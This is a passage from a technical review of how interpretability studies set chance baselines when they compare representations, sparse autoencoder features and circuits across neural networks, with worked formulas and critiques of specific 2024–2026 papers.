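The measure uses a *minimum spanning tree*, the set of links that connects all the inputs with the shortest total length. A tree for *n* inputs has *n* − 1 links, and the score is the share of links that appear in both models' trees. There are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible links, so after a shuffle, each link in one tree has probability 2/*n* of appearing in the other. With 1,024 inputs, the chance value is about 0.002, or about two shared links.

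On the same 204 pairs of models, with the same correction for the search over layers, all the tree scores were significantly above chance. They generally rose with model size, and their rank correlation with neighbourhood overlap was 0.968. The paper concludes that convergence extends beyond local neighbourhoods to global structure.

The two scores are related by construction, though, because a minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour. At least half its links are therefore nearest-neighbour links, so models with similar close neighbours will share many links even if they connect distant groups of inputs differently. The result would be stronger if it held for the remaining links alone. The paper acknowledges that a spanning tree captures only one kind of global structure.

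The researchers next tested how much the models agree on distances. They kept the same neighbours and links but gave each shared one a weight that falls as the two models' distances diverge:

$$w=\exp\left(-\frac{|\log D_1-\log D_2|}{t}\right)$$

Here *D*₁ and *D*₂ are the distances in the two models, after adjusting each model's overall scale, and *t* sets how quickly the weight falls as the two distances differ. If one distance is 10% longer than the other, the weight is 0.91 when *t* is 1, 0.39 when it is 0.1, and almost zero when it is 0.01.

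| Tolerance *t* | Share of neighbourhood score left | Share of tree score left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

A stricter test lowers these scores by design, so the drop is weak evidence. The rise in similarity with model size also flattened as the test became stricter, for both neighbourhoods and trees, which is better evidence. Local and global scores differed clearly only at strict settings. At the strictest setting (*t* = 0.0001), 89.7% of pairs still had a significant neighbourhood score, while 40.2% had a significant tree score. The pattern was similar across 143 pairs of video and text models.

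Other work finds agreement in the geometry of a different part of the model. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) assigns each word a vector in a chosen layer, pointing in the direction that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word. It reports that a single rotation approximately maps one model's vectors onto another's, even between vision and language models. A rotation preserves every distance, so this is a claim about global geometry. The rotation also worked for words not used to fit it, so overfitting can't explain the whole result. But these vectors describe how a layer affects the output, while CKA and overlap compare responses to inputs, so the findings don't necessarily conflict.

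A philosophical objection applies to all these measures. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that the methods used to support the Platonic hypothesis can't determine whether a state represents dogs, fur, or either one, which is known as the *disjunction problem*. Dujmović and colleagues' one-pixel network showed a similar weakness in RSA, and correcting for chance doesn't remove that weakness.

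### The best of 500 attempts

Searching over runs of an algorithm, rather than over layers, can also inflate results. Takahashi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences Between Deep Neural Networks*, compared 27 vision networks with human judgements of similarity among 1,854 objects. The judgements came from 4.7 million trials in which people picked the odd one out of three pictures.

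RSA hardly separated the kinds of network. Its correlations with the human data were around 0.4 for networks trained on labelled images and for most of those trained on images alone, and around 0.5 for CLIP models. RSA takes for granted that the dog in the human data corresponds to the dog in the network. Takahashi and colleagues removed that information and tested whether an algorithm could recover it from the distances between objects. The algorithm looks for the matching Γ that minimises

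$$\sum_{i,j,k,l}(D_{ij}-D'_{kl})^2\,\Gamma_{ik}\Gamma_{jl}$$

where *D* contains the human distances, *D′* contains the network's, and Γ_ik is the weight that links human object *i* to network object *k*. The sum is small if pairs of objects that are close in the human data are matched to pairs that are close in the network. The score is the percentage of objects whose strongest link is to themselves.

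The algorithm can get stuck in a poor solution, so Takahashi and colleagues ran it 500 times for each network with different settings and random starting points. They reported the solution with the smallest sum and the solution with the most correct matches. Only the second choice depends on the correct answers, so a fair baseline for it has to be selected the same way. They generated 500 random matchings, kept the one with the most correct matches, and repeated this 1,000 times.

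A single random matching gets one object right on average, or 0.05%. The number varies between attempts, and by a simple calculation the best of 500 would get about five right, or 0.3%. Comparing the best real solution with a single random attempt would therefore make a useless network look about five times better than chance.

The correction makes little difference for the networks that matched well. Three CLIP models matched about 20% of the objects even when the solution was chosen without using the answers, and one of them matched 26.2%. Most networks trained with labels or captions matched around 10% with their best solutions. The size of the training data is unlikely to explain the CLIP models' advantage, because one of the three learned from only about 12 million captioned images, while SEER, trained on images alone, had about a billion.

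The correction matters more for SEER, whose best solution matched 27 objects (1.46%). This is well above the five or so expected from the best of 500 random matchings, so SEER may have recovered a little of the human structure, although Takahashi and colleagues describe the result as chance level.

That structure could lie in broad categories rather than individual objects. Takahashi and colleagues used 20 categories, assigned by human raters, that cover 1,283 objects. An algorithm that always found the right category but guessed within it would match about 1.6% of these objects correctly. SEER's best category score was only around 25%, so categories probably don't account for all 27 matches. A baseline that shuffled objects within their categories and repeated the 500 runs would show how many matches the categories account for.

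## Matching features from sparse autoencoders

Because single neurons are often a poor unit of study, many researchers use *sparse autoencoders* (SAEs) instead. An SAE is a separate model that learns to express a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. If these directions are the features the network uses, two SAEs trained on the same layer should learn the same ones. To test this, researchers match the directions in one dictionary to those in the other. As with neurons, this requires a search and a chance baseline.

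### More features than neurons

A layer of 4,096 neurons can represent far more than 4,096 features if most features are absent from most inputs. The layer represents each feature as its own direction, and the directions overlap a little. Researchers call this arrangement *superposition*, and it is one reason a neuron may respond to several features.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and three features, with directions 120 degrees apart. Dog is (1, 0), car is (−0.5, 0.87) and tree is (−0.5, −0.87). The next layer reads a feature by multiplying the activations by its direction, adding the products, and treating negative results as zero. A photograph of a dog gives 1 for dog and −0.5 for the other two, so only the dog registers. A dog beside a car gives 0.5 for each of them and −1 for tree, so both register at half strength. If all three are present, the activations cancel and nothing registers.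 The layer can distinguish the features only if they rarely occur together. Neuron 1 reacts to all three features and neuron 2 reacts to two of them, so neither neuron represents a single feature.

Superposition is a property of a whole layer. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* that a single neuron can also respond to several concepts by accident, even in a network with random weights.

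### How an SAE builds its dictionary

An SAE has an encoder, which decides how strongly each feature is active, and a decoder, which adds up the active features' directions. For activations *x*, feature *k* has strength

$$z_k=\max(0,\;w_k\cdot x+\beta_k)$$

and the SAE's reconstruction of the activations is

$$\hat x=b+\sum_k z_k d_k$$

Here *w_k* is the feature's encoder row, *d_k* is its decoder direction, and *β_k* and *b* are constants. Training makes the reconstruction as close to *x* as possible while keeping most of the strengths at zero. Some SAEs keep them at zero by penalizing the total strength. TopK SAEs keep only the *k* largest strengths for each input.

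In the two-neuron example, an SAE with three features could use the dog, car and tree directions as both its encoder rows and its decoder directions. It would then reproduce the activations exactly for any photograph that contains only one of the three objects.

Researchers assume part of what they want to test when they call every entry in the dictionary a feature. An SAE built with 131,072 entries has 131,072 directions, however many features the network has.

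### Matching by direction and by activation

Researchers can match SAE features by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions. This requires no probe dataset, but both SAEs must take activations in the same coordinates as input, which usually means the same layer of the same network. Researchers can also match features by how strongly their activations correlate over a probe dataset, which works for any two networks that can process the same inputs.

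The two methods can disagree. Two features may add the same dog direction, though one is active for any dog and the other only for close-ups of dogs' heads. The cosine between their decoder directions is 1, but their activations may correlate weakly. Comparing encoder rows as well catches some of these cases, because the encoder row largely determines when a feature is active. Conversely, on a dataset where every dog stands on a lawn and every lawn has a dog, a dog feature and a lawn feature have perfectly correlated activations, even if their directions are unrelated.

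### What chance gives for directions

The cosine between two random directions in *d* dimensions averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√*d*. In 4,096 dimensions that is 1/64, or about 0.016. If an SAE feature is compared with 131,072 random directions, its highest cosine averages about 0.07, which is 4.45 standard deviations above zero. Most studies require a cosine of at least 0.7, or about 45 standard deviations above zero, which random directions would practically never reach.

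This baseline is too easy to beat because real SAE directions are not spread evenly over all the dimensions. Activations usually vary much more along some directions than others, and an SAE reduces its reconstruction error most by concentrating its dictionary where they vary. The table shows how the baseline changes when the 131,072 random directions lie in fewer dimensions.

| Dimensions available | Average best cosine among 131,072 random directions |
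|---|---|
| 4,096 | 0.07 |
| 1,000 | 0.14 |
| 200 | 0.31 |
| 50 | 0.58 |
| 30 | 0.71 |

If a group of features occupied only 30 dimensions, a typical feature could reach the usual threshold by luck.

Features can also match because two SAEs began training with the same random directions, in which case any feature that barely moves will match its counterpart perfectly. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a large public collection, used the same seed. They think an earlier study's success in matching Gemma Scope features between neighbouring layers probably depended on this shared seed.

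### Two seeds, one network

Paulo and Belrose varied only the SAE's starting seed, keeping the language model, the training text and its order the same. For each pair of SAEs, they matched the features one-to-one twice, once using the encoder rows and once using the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared only if both matchings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

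Only about 30% of features were shared for SAEs with 131,072 features trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B, compared with 42% for SAEs with 32,768 features trained on the much smaller Pythia-160M. The cosines on Pythia fell into two groups, one high and one low, which makes the 0.7 cutoff less arbitrary than if they were spread evenly. Using each feature's best match instead of a one-to-one assignment left the shared percentage almost unchanged.

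Training more SAEs reduced the share of features without a partner, but slowly. With two SAEs on Pythia-160M, 58% of the features had no partner, and with nine, about 35% had no partner in any of the other eight. The curve Paulo and Belrose fitted to this decline levelled off above zero, so some features may never recur however many SAEs researchers train.

Some of the unmatched features were interpretable. Paulo and Belrose asked a language model to describe when each feature was active, then tested whether the description could be used to pick out text that activated it (chance was 50%). One unmatched feature responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its description was right 86.5% of the time, but its cosine similarity with its assigned partner in the other SAE was only 0.10. Features that recurred in more SAEs had better descriptions on average, but a feature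 with a clear description may still be missing from a second SAE.

The share of matching features also depends on the SAE's design and training. It fell when Paulo and Belrose enlarged the dictionary or allowed more features to be active at once, and rose with longer training. Earlier studies had reported that SAEs trained on GPT-2 shared more than 90% of their features. Those SAEs were smaller and used a sparsity penalty instead of the TopK rule, and Paulo and Belrose also found higher agreement with penalty-based SAEs. The 30% therefore describes only one kind of SAE on one layer of one model.

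### More training data

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on activations from 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared them with a reference trained on 500 million. Training on 25 or 50 million tokens gave nearly as good a reconstruction of activations as the reference, and training on 5 million gave only a modestly worse one.

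The features took far more data to stabilize. Under a strict matching rule for encoders and decoders, an SAE on the language model Gemma-2-2B shared 2% of its features with the reference after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million. An SAE can therefore perform well even if another training run would not reproduce its dictionary.

A shortage of data may not explain all of the remaining 71%, because Paulo and Belrose's SAEs disagreed about most features despite being trained on exactly the same text. Ghosh and colleagues prove that more data makes the dictionaries converge, but only under certain conditions. One is that a single dictionary is best, apart from the order of its features. If several dictionaries are equally good, two SAEs can learn different ones however much data they are trained on.

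Their paper also explains why the matching rule needs a minimum cosine. A feature with no counterpart may get the same partner in both the encoder and decoder assignments because that partner is the best one left, with a cosine of perhaps 0.3. Agreement between the two assignments is therefore much weaker evidence of a match than a high cosine is.

### Larger dictionaries and different data

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, are more optimistic that a single best dictionary exists. They assume that every activation vector is a sum of a few "atomic" directions from a fixed list. They prove that if the inputs combine these directions in enough different ways, no other dictionary can describe every vector exactly with fewer active features per input. A smaller dictionary could describe every vector exactly only by using at least twice as many active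 features for some inputs.

In their illustration, a person always sees a tree next to a sidewalk and invents one word for both. The word saves space until the person wants to describe a tree alone, which requires a second word meaning "no sidewalk". Separate words for tree and sidewalk would have been at least as efficient.

The theorem leads to testable predictions, though Peng and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't prove networks have atomic features. A small SAE should learn the most common atoms, and a larger one should learn the same atoms plus rarer ones. SAEs trained on different text should share the atoms that are common in both.

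They trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 features on two models that turn a text into a single vector, one from Google's Gemini family and one based on Llama. In the SAEs with 4,096 features, 72.6% of the directions for the Gemini model and 69.4% for the Llama-based model had a match with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in every larger SAE. When they required an activation correlation of 0.7 instead, the shares were 59.7% and 66.4%.

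These figures are far higher than Paulo and Belrose's 30%, but the two studies divide by different totals. About 70% of 4,096 is roughly 2,900 features, which is only 2% of the largest dictionary's 131,072. Two dictionaries of that size could both contain those 2,900 and still differ in most of their other features. Peng and colleagues also matched directions by the decoder alone, while Paulo and Belrose required the encoder to match as well. The two studies also used different kinds of model.

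To test the prediction about training data, Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 features on different collections of text, including one built from Wikipedia and one without it. Between 26% and 59% of directions matched, depending on the pair of collections. As a baseline, they tried to match the principal components of the same collections. At most 15% of these matched, and the median was 1%.

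The baseline shows that the collections differ enough to change their principal components, but it may be too easy to beat. Principal components must be perpendicular, and when two have similar variance, a small change in the data can mix them. SAE directions don't have this weakness, so they could match more often even if they captured nothing beyond the general shape of the data. An SAE trained on random data of the same shape would be a harder baseline to beat.

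Peng and colleagues also propose an explanation for *feature splitting*, in which a broad feature of a small SAE is replaced by several narrow ones in a larger SAE. Their theory predicts that the broad feature will return in an even larger SAE. Consistent with this, a feature for words beginning with "a" became harder to find as the SAEs grew, then easier again at the largest sizes. But this pattern disappeared when they allowed the smaller SAEs as many active features as the largest ones, so the limit on active features may cause much of the splitting.

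### Shared subspaces without shared features

Two SAEs can disagree about every feature and still describe the same region of activation space. Suppose one SAE uses the three perpendicular directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the other uses

$$\tfrac13(2,-1,2),\quad \tfrac13(2,2,-1),\quad \tfrac13(-1,2,2)$$

These are also perpendicular, and both sets span the same three-dimensional space. But every cosine between the sets is either 0.67 or −0.33, so no pair reaches 0.7, and a study that counts matches would find that the SAEs share no features.

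*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) tests for this pattern in real SAEs. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2, varying only the seed. For each feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a direction with a cosine similarity to that feature of at least 0.7. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%.

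The average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. Most features recurred either in nearly every run or in almost none, and the first group was larger. The average is higher than the shares Paulo and Belrose found, but the two studies used different models and dictionary sizes, and this matching rule requires only the decoder directions to agree.

Removing stable features damaged the SAE's reconstruction and the language model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Stable features were active more often, on 0.44% of tokens compared with 0.18% for unstable features, but removing four times as many unstable features more than offset this difference. Unstable features also tended to respond to the surface form of the text. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11.3% for stable features.

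Gerasimov and colleagues then measured each group's effective rank, which counts dimensions according to how evenly the directions use them. It was about 59 to 65% of the layer's dimensions for the unstable directions and 80 to 81% for the stable ones. A subspace fitted to the unstable directions from one seed described those from another seed nearly as well as those from its own seed. They conclude that SAEs often find the same subspace but divide it into different directions.

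Overlap between subspaces also needs a chance baseline, which is much higher than the baseline for single directions. If two random subspaces each cover 60% of a space's dimensions, one captures on average 60% of the squared length of any direction in the other. An overlap of 60% between the unstable subspaces would therefore be no better than chance. This baseline doesn't affect the finding that unstable features occupy fewer dimensions than stable ones.

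Gerasimov and colleagues also simulated data with known features confined to a few dimensions. SAEs recovered the subspace but not the individual features. This supports their explanation but shows only that the mechanism can occur.

### Comparing SAEs from different language models

Cosine similarity cannot compare directions from language models whose layers have different widths. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) therefore matched features by activation and then compared the arrangement of their directions. The pairs of models included two sizes of Pythia, two generations of Gemma, and Llama 3 with Llama 3.1.

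1. Run the same text through both models and pair each feature in one SAE with its most correlated feature in the other.
2. Remove pairs that respond mostly to punctuation, spaces or other formatting, and keep only those that share a keyword among their five most activating tokens.
3. Remove pairs that use the same partner as another pair.
4. Compare the two sets of decoder directions with SVCCA and RSA, treating each pair of features as one item.
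5. Pair the features at random many times, repeat the comparison, and calculate a p-value.

Lan and colleagues report high similarity between the middle layers of several pairs of models. Their version of RSA uses distances between features rather than between inputs. A high score means that features close together in one model, such as "king" and "queen", tend to have partners that are close together in the other.

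Random pairing is an easy baseline to beat because it mixes up topics as well as individual pairs. If every emotion feature in one model were paired with some emotion feature in the other, the arrangements would look similar even if no pair were correct. Lan and colleagues therefore also test features from a single category, such as emotions, and shuffle the pairs only within that category. They report notable similarity within these groups too.

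The filtering in steps 2 and 3 limits the conclusion to the features that remain. Lan and colleagues found that removing the formatting pairs raised the scores considerably, and they suggest that many of those pairs were poor matches. Filtering is a reasonable way to study good matches, but the resulting scores don't measure how many features in either dictionary have a counterpart in the other.

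### The same features up to a rotation?

Even when two language models have layers of the same width, their coordinates may differ. *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, by the independent researcher Jordan McCann, claims that separately trained copies of a model compute the same function in coordinates that differ by a random rotation.

McCann's main evidence is how well an SAE trained on one copy reconstructs another copy's activations. The score is explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always predicting the average activation. On nine copies of Pythia-70M, the score fell to −2.11 at the worst place in the network. After McCann rotated the other copy's activations to fit the first's, the score rose to between 0.85 and 0.99.

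However, good reconstruction doesn't require the same features. In a smaller model that McCann also tested, an SAE scored 0.94 to 0.98 on random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations. The noise contained none of the model's features, so an SAE can apparently score well on any data with the right mean and covariance. A rotation that lines up the means and covariances of two copies' activations could produce most of the improvement on its own.

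The correlations between features are a more direct test and support a weaker claim. On Pythia-70M, the average correlation between a feature's activations on two copies was between 0.01 and 0.08 before rotation and between 0.25 and 0.44 after it. Rotation recovers part of the agreement, and McCann acknowledges that the copies also differ in some other way.

Another of McCann's results is hard to reconcile with a random rotation. SAEs trained separately on different copies had very similar decoder directions before any rotation, with best cosines averaging 0.91 to 0.93. If the coordinates really differed by a random rotation, the best match among 4,096 directions in 512 dimensions should have a cosine of only about 0.16. The SAEs may have started from the same random directions and moved little. McCann used only 65,536 tokens to train and test them, far fewer than the 5 million Ghosh and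 colleagues used when they found 2% agreement. If so, we can't infer anything about the language models from the high cosines.

The evidence also comes from one author and two small models, one with 71 million parameters and one with 104,448 that was trained to check brackets. In a post about the paper, *Features of SAEs are universal* (2026), McCann says the claim is untested on models with 10 billion parameters or more, and asks readers to scrutinise the evidence that the rotations are random. Anyone with two open models of the same width could run the test with little compute.

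### Features of untrained networks

SAE features could also match between networks because of the text rather than anything the networks learned. Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on the Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on the same models with random weights. They used a language model to describe 100 features from each SAE and tested how well the descriptions predicted which tokens activated each feature.

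In many settings, the random networks scored about as well as the trained ones. The gap was wider in small models than in large ones. As a control, Heap and colleagues replaced every token's input with fresh random noise, so that the same word had a different input each time it appeared. Scores then fell close to chance. The random networks' features therefore seem to get their meaning from the text, which these networks pass on in scrambled form.

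However, features in later layers of trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens, as would be expected of more abstract concepts, while features in random networks responded to only one or a few tokens at every depth. For example, a random network can easily have a feature for the word "lion", but it is less likely to have one for threats or sarcasm.

Single-token features in untrained networks affect activation matching more than direction matching. If two untrained networks both have a feature for "lion", the two features will correlate strongly on any text. A study that matches SAE features across models by activation should therefore repeat the search on untrained versions of those models, and report separately how many of the matched features respond to more than one token.

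### Does removing a matched feature have the same effect?

A match matters most to researchers who want to change what a network does. They often *ablate* a feature, which means subtracting its contribution from the activations and letting the network continue running. If two features are the same, ablating either should change the output in the same way. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) tested this on two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. This Li is a different researcher from the Li who compared four image networks in 2015.

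In each of three settings, Li trained five SAEs that differed only in seed, sampled 128 features from each, and found every feature's partner in the other four by one-to-one assignment on decoder cosine. This gave 2,560 matched pairs per setting. Li then ablated each feature and, separately, its partner, and measured how far apart the two effects were:

$$\epsilon=\frac{\sum\|\delta'-\delta\|^2}{\sum\|\delta\|^2}$$

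Here *δ* is the change in the model's output from ablating the feature, *δ′* is the change from ablating its partner, and the sums are over 500 photographs that the SAEs were not trained on. A pair passed if *ε* was at most 0.25. For example, a partner would just pass if ablating it always changed the output in the same direction as ablating the feature, but by half as much.

Li called a match strong if both its encoder and decoder cosines were above 0.7.

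| Setting | Matched pairs that passed | Strong matches | Strong matches that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 304 (12%) | 512 | 208 (41%) |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 1,057 (41%) | 1,338 | 281 (21%) |
| DINOv2, layer 11, half-size dictionary | 1,790 (70%) | 2,016 | 226 (11%) |

No weak match passed in any of these settings, so a high cosine was necessary but not sufficient.

To test how often unrelated features pass, Li kept the trained SAEs and shuffled the partners among the sampled features. None of the 4,608 shuffled pairs passed. When the same features had their proper partners, 54, 230 and 356 pairs passed in the three settings, out of 512 in each. Li added this control after seeing the main results, but scored it on new photographs. Another control used SAEs trained on random data with the same covariance as the real activations, and only one of 5,120 pairs passed. Matching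 the covariance alone is therefore not enough to pass the test, at least in the two settings where Li tried it.

The shuffled control is still easy to beat because it usually pairs a feature with an unrelated one, so it doesn't test whether a fur feature could stand in for a dog feature. Pairing each feature with its second-best match would test that. The 4,608 pairs also reuse the same 384 features, so they provide less evidence than 4,608 independent pairs would.

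A simple formula explains why so many strong matches fail. Li measured the difference between the two features' contributions at the layer where the ablation takes place, before the rest of the network runs. Relative to the size of the first contribution, the squared difference is

$$1+r^2-2rc\rho$$

where *c* is the decoder cosine, *ρ* is the cosine between the features' activations, and *r* is the ratio of their strengths. Even with the most favourable *r*, this is at most 0.25 only if *cρ* is at least 0.87. A pair with a decoder cosine of 0.7 can't get below 0.51, even if the two features are active on exactly the same parts of every image. The usual threshold of 0.7 is thus enough to rule out chance but too low to show that two features are interchangeable. When Li fitted thresholds to predict which pairs would pass, the decoder cosine had to be at least 0.96 and the encoder cosine at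 least 0.71.

A high decoder cosine isn't enough either. Li made copies of each SAE that kept every decoder direction but swapped the encoder rows among the features. Each feature and its partner in the copy then had a decoder cosine of exactly 1 but were active on different parts of the images, and none of the 640 pairs passed.

Combining features from the second SAE rarely replaced a missing match. Li fitted a weighted sum of all the second SAE's features to each feature's contribution, and at most 11 pairs passed in any of the three settings, which had 2,048, 1,222 and 544 weakly matched pairs. Two SAEs may span the same subspace, as Gerasimov and colleagues found on GPT-2, but a sum of one SAE's features may still not reproduce a feature from the other, because each feature has its own rule for when it is active.

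The formula at the ablated layer predicted the result of the full test for about 99% of pairs, so researchers could use it to screen matches with less computation. It was wrong for some pairs. One pair in DINOv2 had a difference of 0.178 at the ablated layer, which was small enough to pass, but later layers enlarged it to 0.451 at the output. The pair still failed on photographs that had not been used to select it.

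## Comparing circuits with random circuits

Matching features one at a time doesn't show how a network combines them. To compare these combinations, researchers extract a circuit for each of two tasks or datasets and measure how much the circuits overlap. They may also rank a circuit's performance among random circuits of the same size. Both methods depend on what counts as a random circuit.

### How researchers extract a circuit

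Researchers first treat the network as a graph. In a transformer, the nodes are usually attention heads, which move information between tokens, and MLP blocks, which process each token separately. An edge connects two nodes if the later one receives the earlier one's output as input.

They also need a task and pairs of inputs. Each pair has a *clean* input, which contains the information needed for the task, and a *corrupted* input, which lacks it. The main task in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* is copying. The clean input is a list of words that starts to repeat, as in A B C D … A B C, and the model should continue with D. The corrupted input replaces the second A B C with random words.

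An algorithm called ACDC then works through the edges:

1. Run the network on both inputs and store the signals that pass along every edge.
2. On the clean input, replace one edge's signal with the corrupted one.
3. If the output changes by less than a set threshold, leave the edge out. Otherwise, restore it.
4. Repeat for every edge, keeping the earlier removals in place. The edges that remain are the circuit.

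Faster methods estimate each edge's effect from gradients instead of testing it. Others train a mask that switches parts of the network on or off. With any of these methods, the circuit depends on the inputs and settings as well as on the network.

### How much two random circuits overlap

The *overlap* of two circuits is the share of one circuit's components that also belong to the other. The *Jaccard index* divides the number of shared components by the number that appear in either circuit:

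$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

Suppose a network has *n* components and two random circuits each keep a fraction *p* of them. A component has probability *p*² of being in both, so the circuits share *p*²*n* components on average. Each circuit contains *pn*, so the expected overlap is *p*²*n*/*pn*, or simply *p*. The two circuits together contain 2*pn* − *p*²*n* different components, which gives

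$$J_{\text{chance}}\approx\frac{p^2n}{2pn-p^2n}=\frac{p}{2-p}$$

Two random 5% circuits therefore overlap by 5% and have a Jaccard index of about 2.6%. For 50% circuits, the figures are 50% and 33%. If the circuits differ in size, the overlap depends on which circuit's size is used as the denominator. A 5% circuit shares 20% of its components with a random 20% circuit, which shares 5% of its components with the smaller one.

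### Circuits for different tasks in GPT-2

Ge, Rudzicz and Zhu (2024), in *Understanding Language Model Circuits through Knowledge Editing*, trained masks over the individual parameters of GPT-2 to find circuits for several tasks. These included judging whether a cat is a kind of animal, checking the agreement between words such as "this" and their nouns, and recognising risk-averse answers. Circuits with 5% of the parameters overlapped by 13 to 18%. Their overlap with a random circuit was within 0.03 percentage points of the expected 5%.

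Circuits with 50% of the parameters overlapped by 58 to 61%, about 1.2 times chance, compared with roughly three times chance for the small circuits. This comparison is misleading because the overlap between 50% circuits can't exceed twice chance. Another correction divides the excess over chance by the largest possible excess, (overlap − *p*)/(1 − *p*). This gives 0.08 to 0.14 for the small circuits and 0.16 to 0.22 for the large ones, so the large circuits are more alike by this measure.

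Both sets of circuits clearly share more parameters than uniformly random ones. Some parameters may be useful for almost any task, so the overlap doesn't show that these tasks have anything in common.

### When some components appear in every circuit

Suppose a network has 1,000 components and every circuit keeps 50. Forty of the 50 are always the same, perhaps because they keep the activations at a workable size, and the other ten are random. Any two circuits then overlap by about 80%, even though they share nothing specific to their tasks.

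In general, if component *i* has probability *p_i* of being selected for an arbitrary task, two unrelated circuits overlap by

$$\frac{\sum_i p_i^2}{\sum_i p_i}=\bar p+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(p)}{\bar p}$$

where *p̄* is the average probability. The uniform baseline keeps the first term and drops the second, so it's too low whenever some components are selected more often than others.

Ge and colleagues found that the masks for the 5% circuits selected 37% of the parameters in LayerNorm, the steps that rescale activations, but only 4 to 5% of those in attention and MLP layers. They describe LayerNorm as making up a larger share of the circuits than attention or MLP layers, which can't be right. LayerNorm has only about 38,000 of GPT-2's 124 million parameters, so it would be less than 1% of a 5% circuit even if the masks selected all of it. LayerNorm is also too small to explain the overlap, because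 a baseline matched by type of component would still be about 5%. The masks might favour certain layers, or parameters with large values, but Ge and colleagues didn't test this.

Matching random circuits to the real ones by layer can greatly raise the chance overlap. If two 5% circuits both take all their components from the same two of 12 equal layers, each contains 30% of the components in those layers, so their chance overlap is 30% rather than 5%. A stricter approach is to extract circuits for many unrelated tasks, count how often each component appears, and draw random circuits with the same frequencies. In the example with 1,000 components, this would give the correct baseline of 80%.

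### Extracting the same circuit twice

Random circuits show how much overlap to expect if two tasks share nothing. Researchers also need to know how much to expect if the tasks are identical. They can measure this by extracting a circuit for one task several times, from different samples of inputs. Ge and colleagues don't report such a comparison. If two extractions for the same task also overlapped by only 18%, then the 18% overlap between circuits for different tasks would be about as high as the method could show.

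Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, made this comparison for image transformers. They extracted a circuit for each class of object, using photographs with the object erased as the corrupted inputs. Two circuits for the same class had a Jaccard index of 0.6 to 0.8, depending on the sample of photographs. Circuits for different classes were clearly less similar, but related classes had more edges in common. The circuits for two breeds of corgi shared many more edges with each other than with the circuit for a revolver, which was closest to those for rifles. Circuits differed more between classes than between repeated extractions for the same class, which is good evidence that they contain something specific to the class.

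Repeated extraction doesn't always give such consistent results. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested gradient-based methods on GPT-2 and two versions of Llama 3.2. The average Jaccard index between circuits for the same task was 0.56 with resampled inputs, 0.79 with newly generated datasets and 0.80 with paraphrased prompts. Resampling changed the circuits more than new data did, which is odd because resampling is meant to imitate drawing new data of the same size. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its index is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples.

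Part of the instability comes from the gradient approximation. When the researchers exactly measured each edge's effect in GPT-2, it typically varied between inputs by about half its average size, whereas the gradient estimates often varied by more than their average size.

Changing the settings had an even larger effect. Méloux and colleagues extracted 330 circuits from GPT-2 for the single task of completing a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Of GPT-2's 32,491 edges, only 464 appeared in any circuit, and 94 appeared in at least 30% of the circuits. The paper says seven edges appeared in over 80% of circuits, but its list of frequencies has only four above 80% and seven above 70%.

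These circuits were unstable but far from random. The published frequencies imply that they averaged at least 56 edges. Together, 330 random circuits of that size would have used about 14,000 different edges instead of 464.

Small circuits drawn uniformly at random overlap so rarely that even poor agreement exceeds chance. In one Llama model, two settings gave circuits of nine and six edges for the same task, with only one edge in common (a Jaccard index of 0.071). Two random circuits of those sizes would share an edge only about once in 600 tries in GPT-2's graph, and less often in Llama's larger one. The overlap is therefore statistically significant, even though 13 of the 14 distinct edges appear in only one of the circuits.

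### Circuits for common and rare words

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compares repeated extractions with extractions from different inputs while keeping the task fixed. The researchers sorted words into four bands by how often they appear in the training text of the Pythia language models. They extracted circuits for the copying task from each band and from a mixture of all four. They used three samples of words for each of these five conditions in each of five models, which gave 75 circuits.

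The table gives the average Jaccard index between circuits from different bands and between repeated extractions from one band. The chance column is calculated from the average share of edges the circuits kept.

| Model | Edges kept | Chance | Different bands | Same band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 30.9% | 0.18 | 0.763 | 0.795 |
| Pythia-160M | 12.3% | 0.07 | 0.557 | 0.589 |
| Pythia-410M | 4.4% | 0.02 | 0.430 | 0.446 |
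| Pythia-1B | 9.1% | 0.05 | 0.465 | 0.478 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2.8% | 0.01 | 0.366 | 0.385 |

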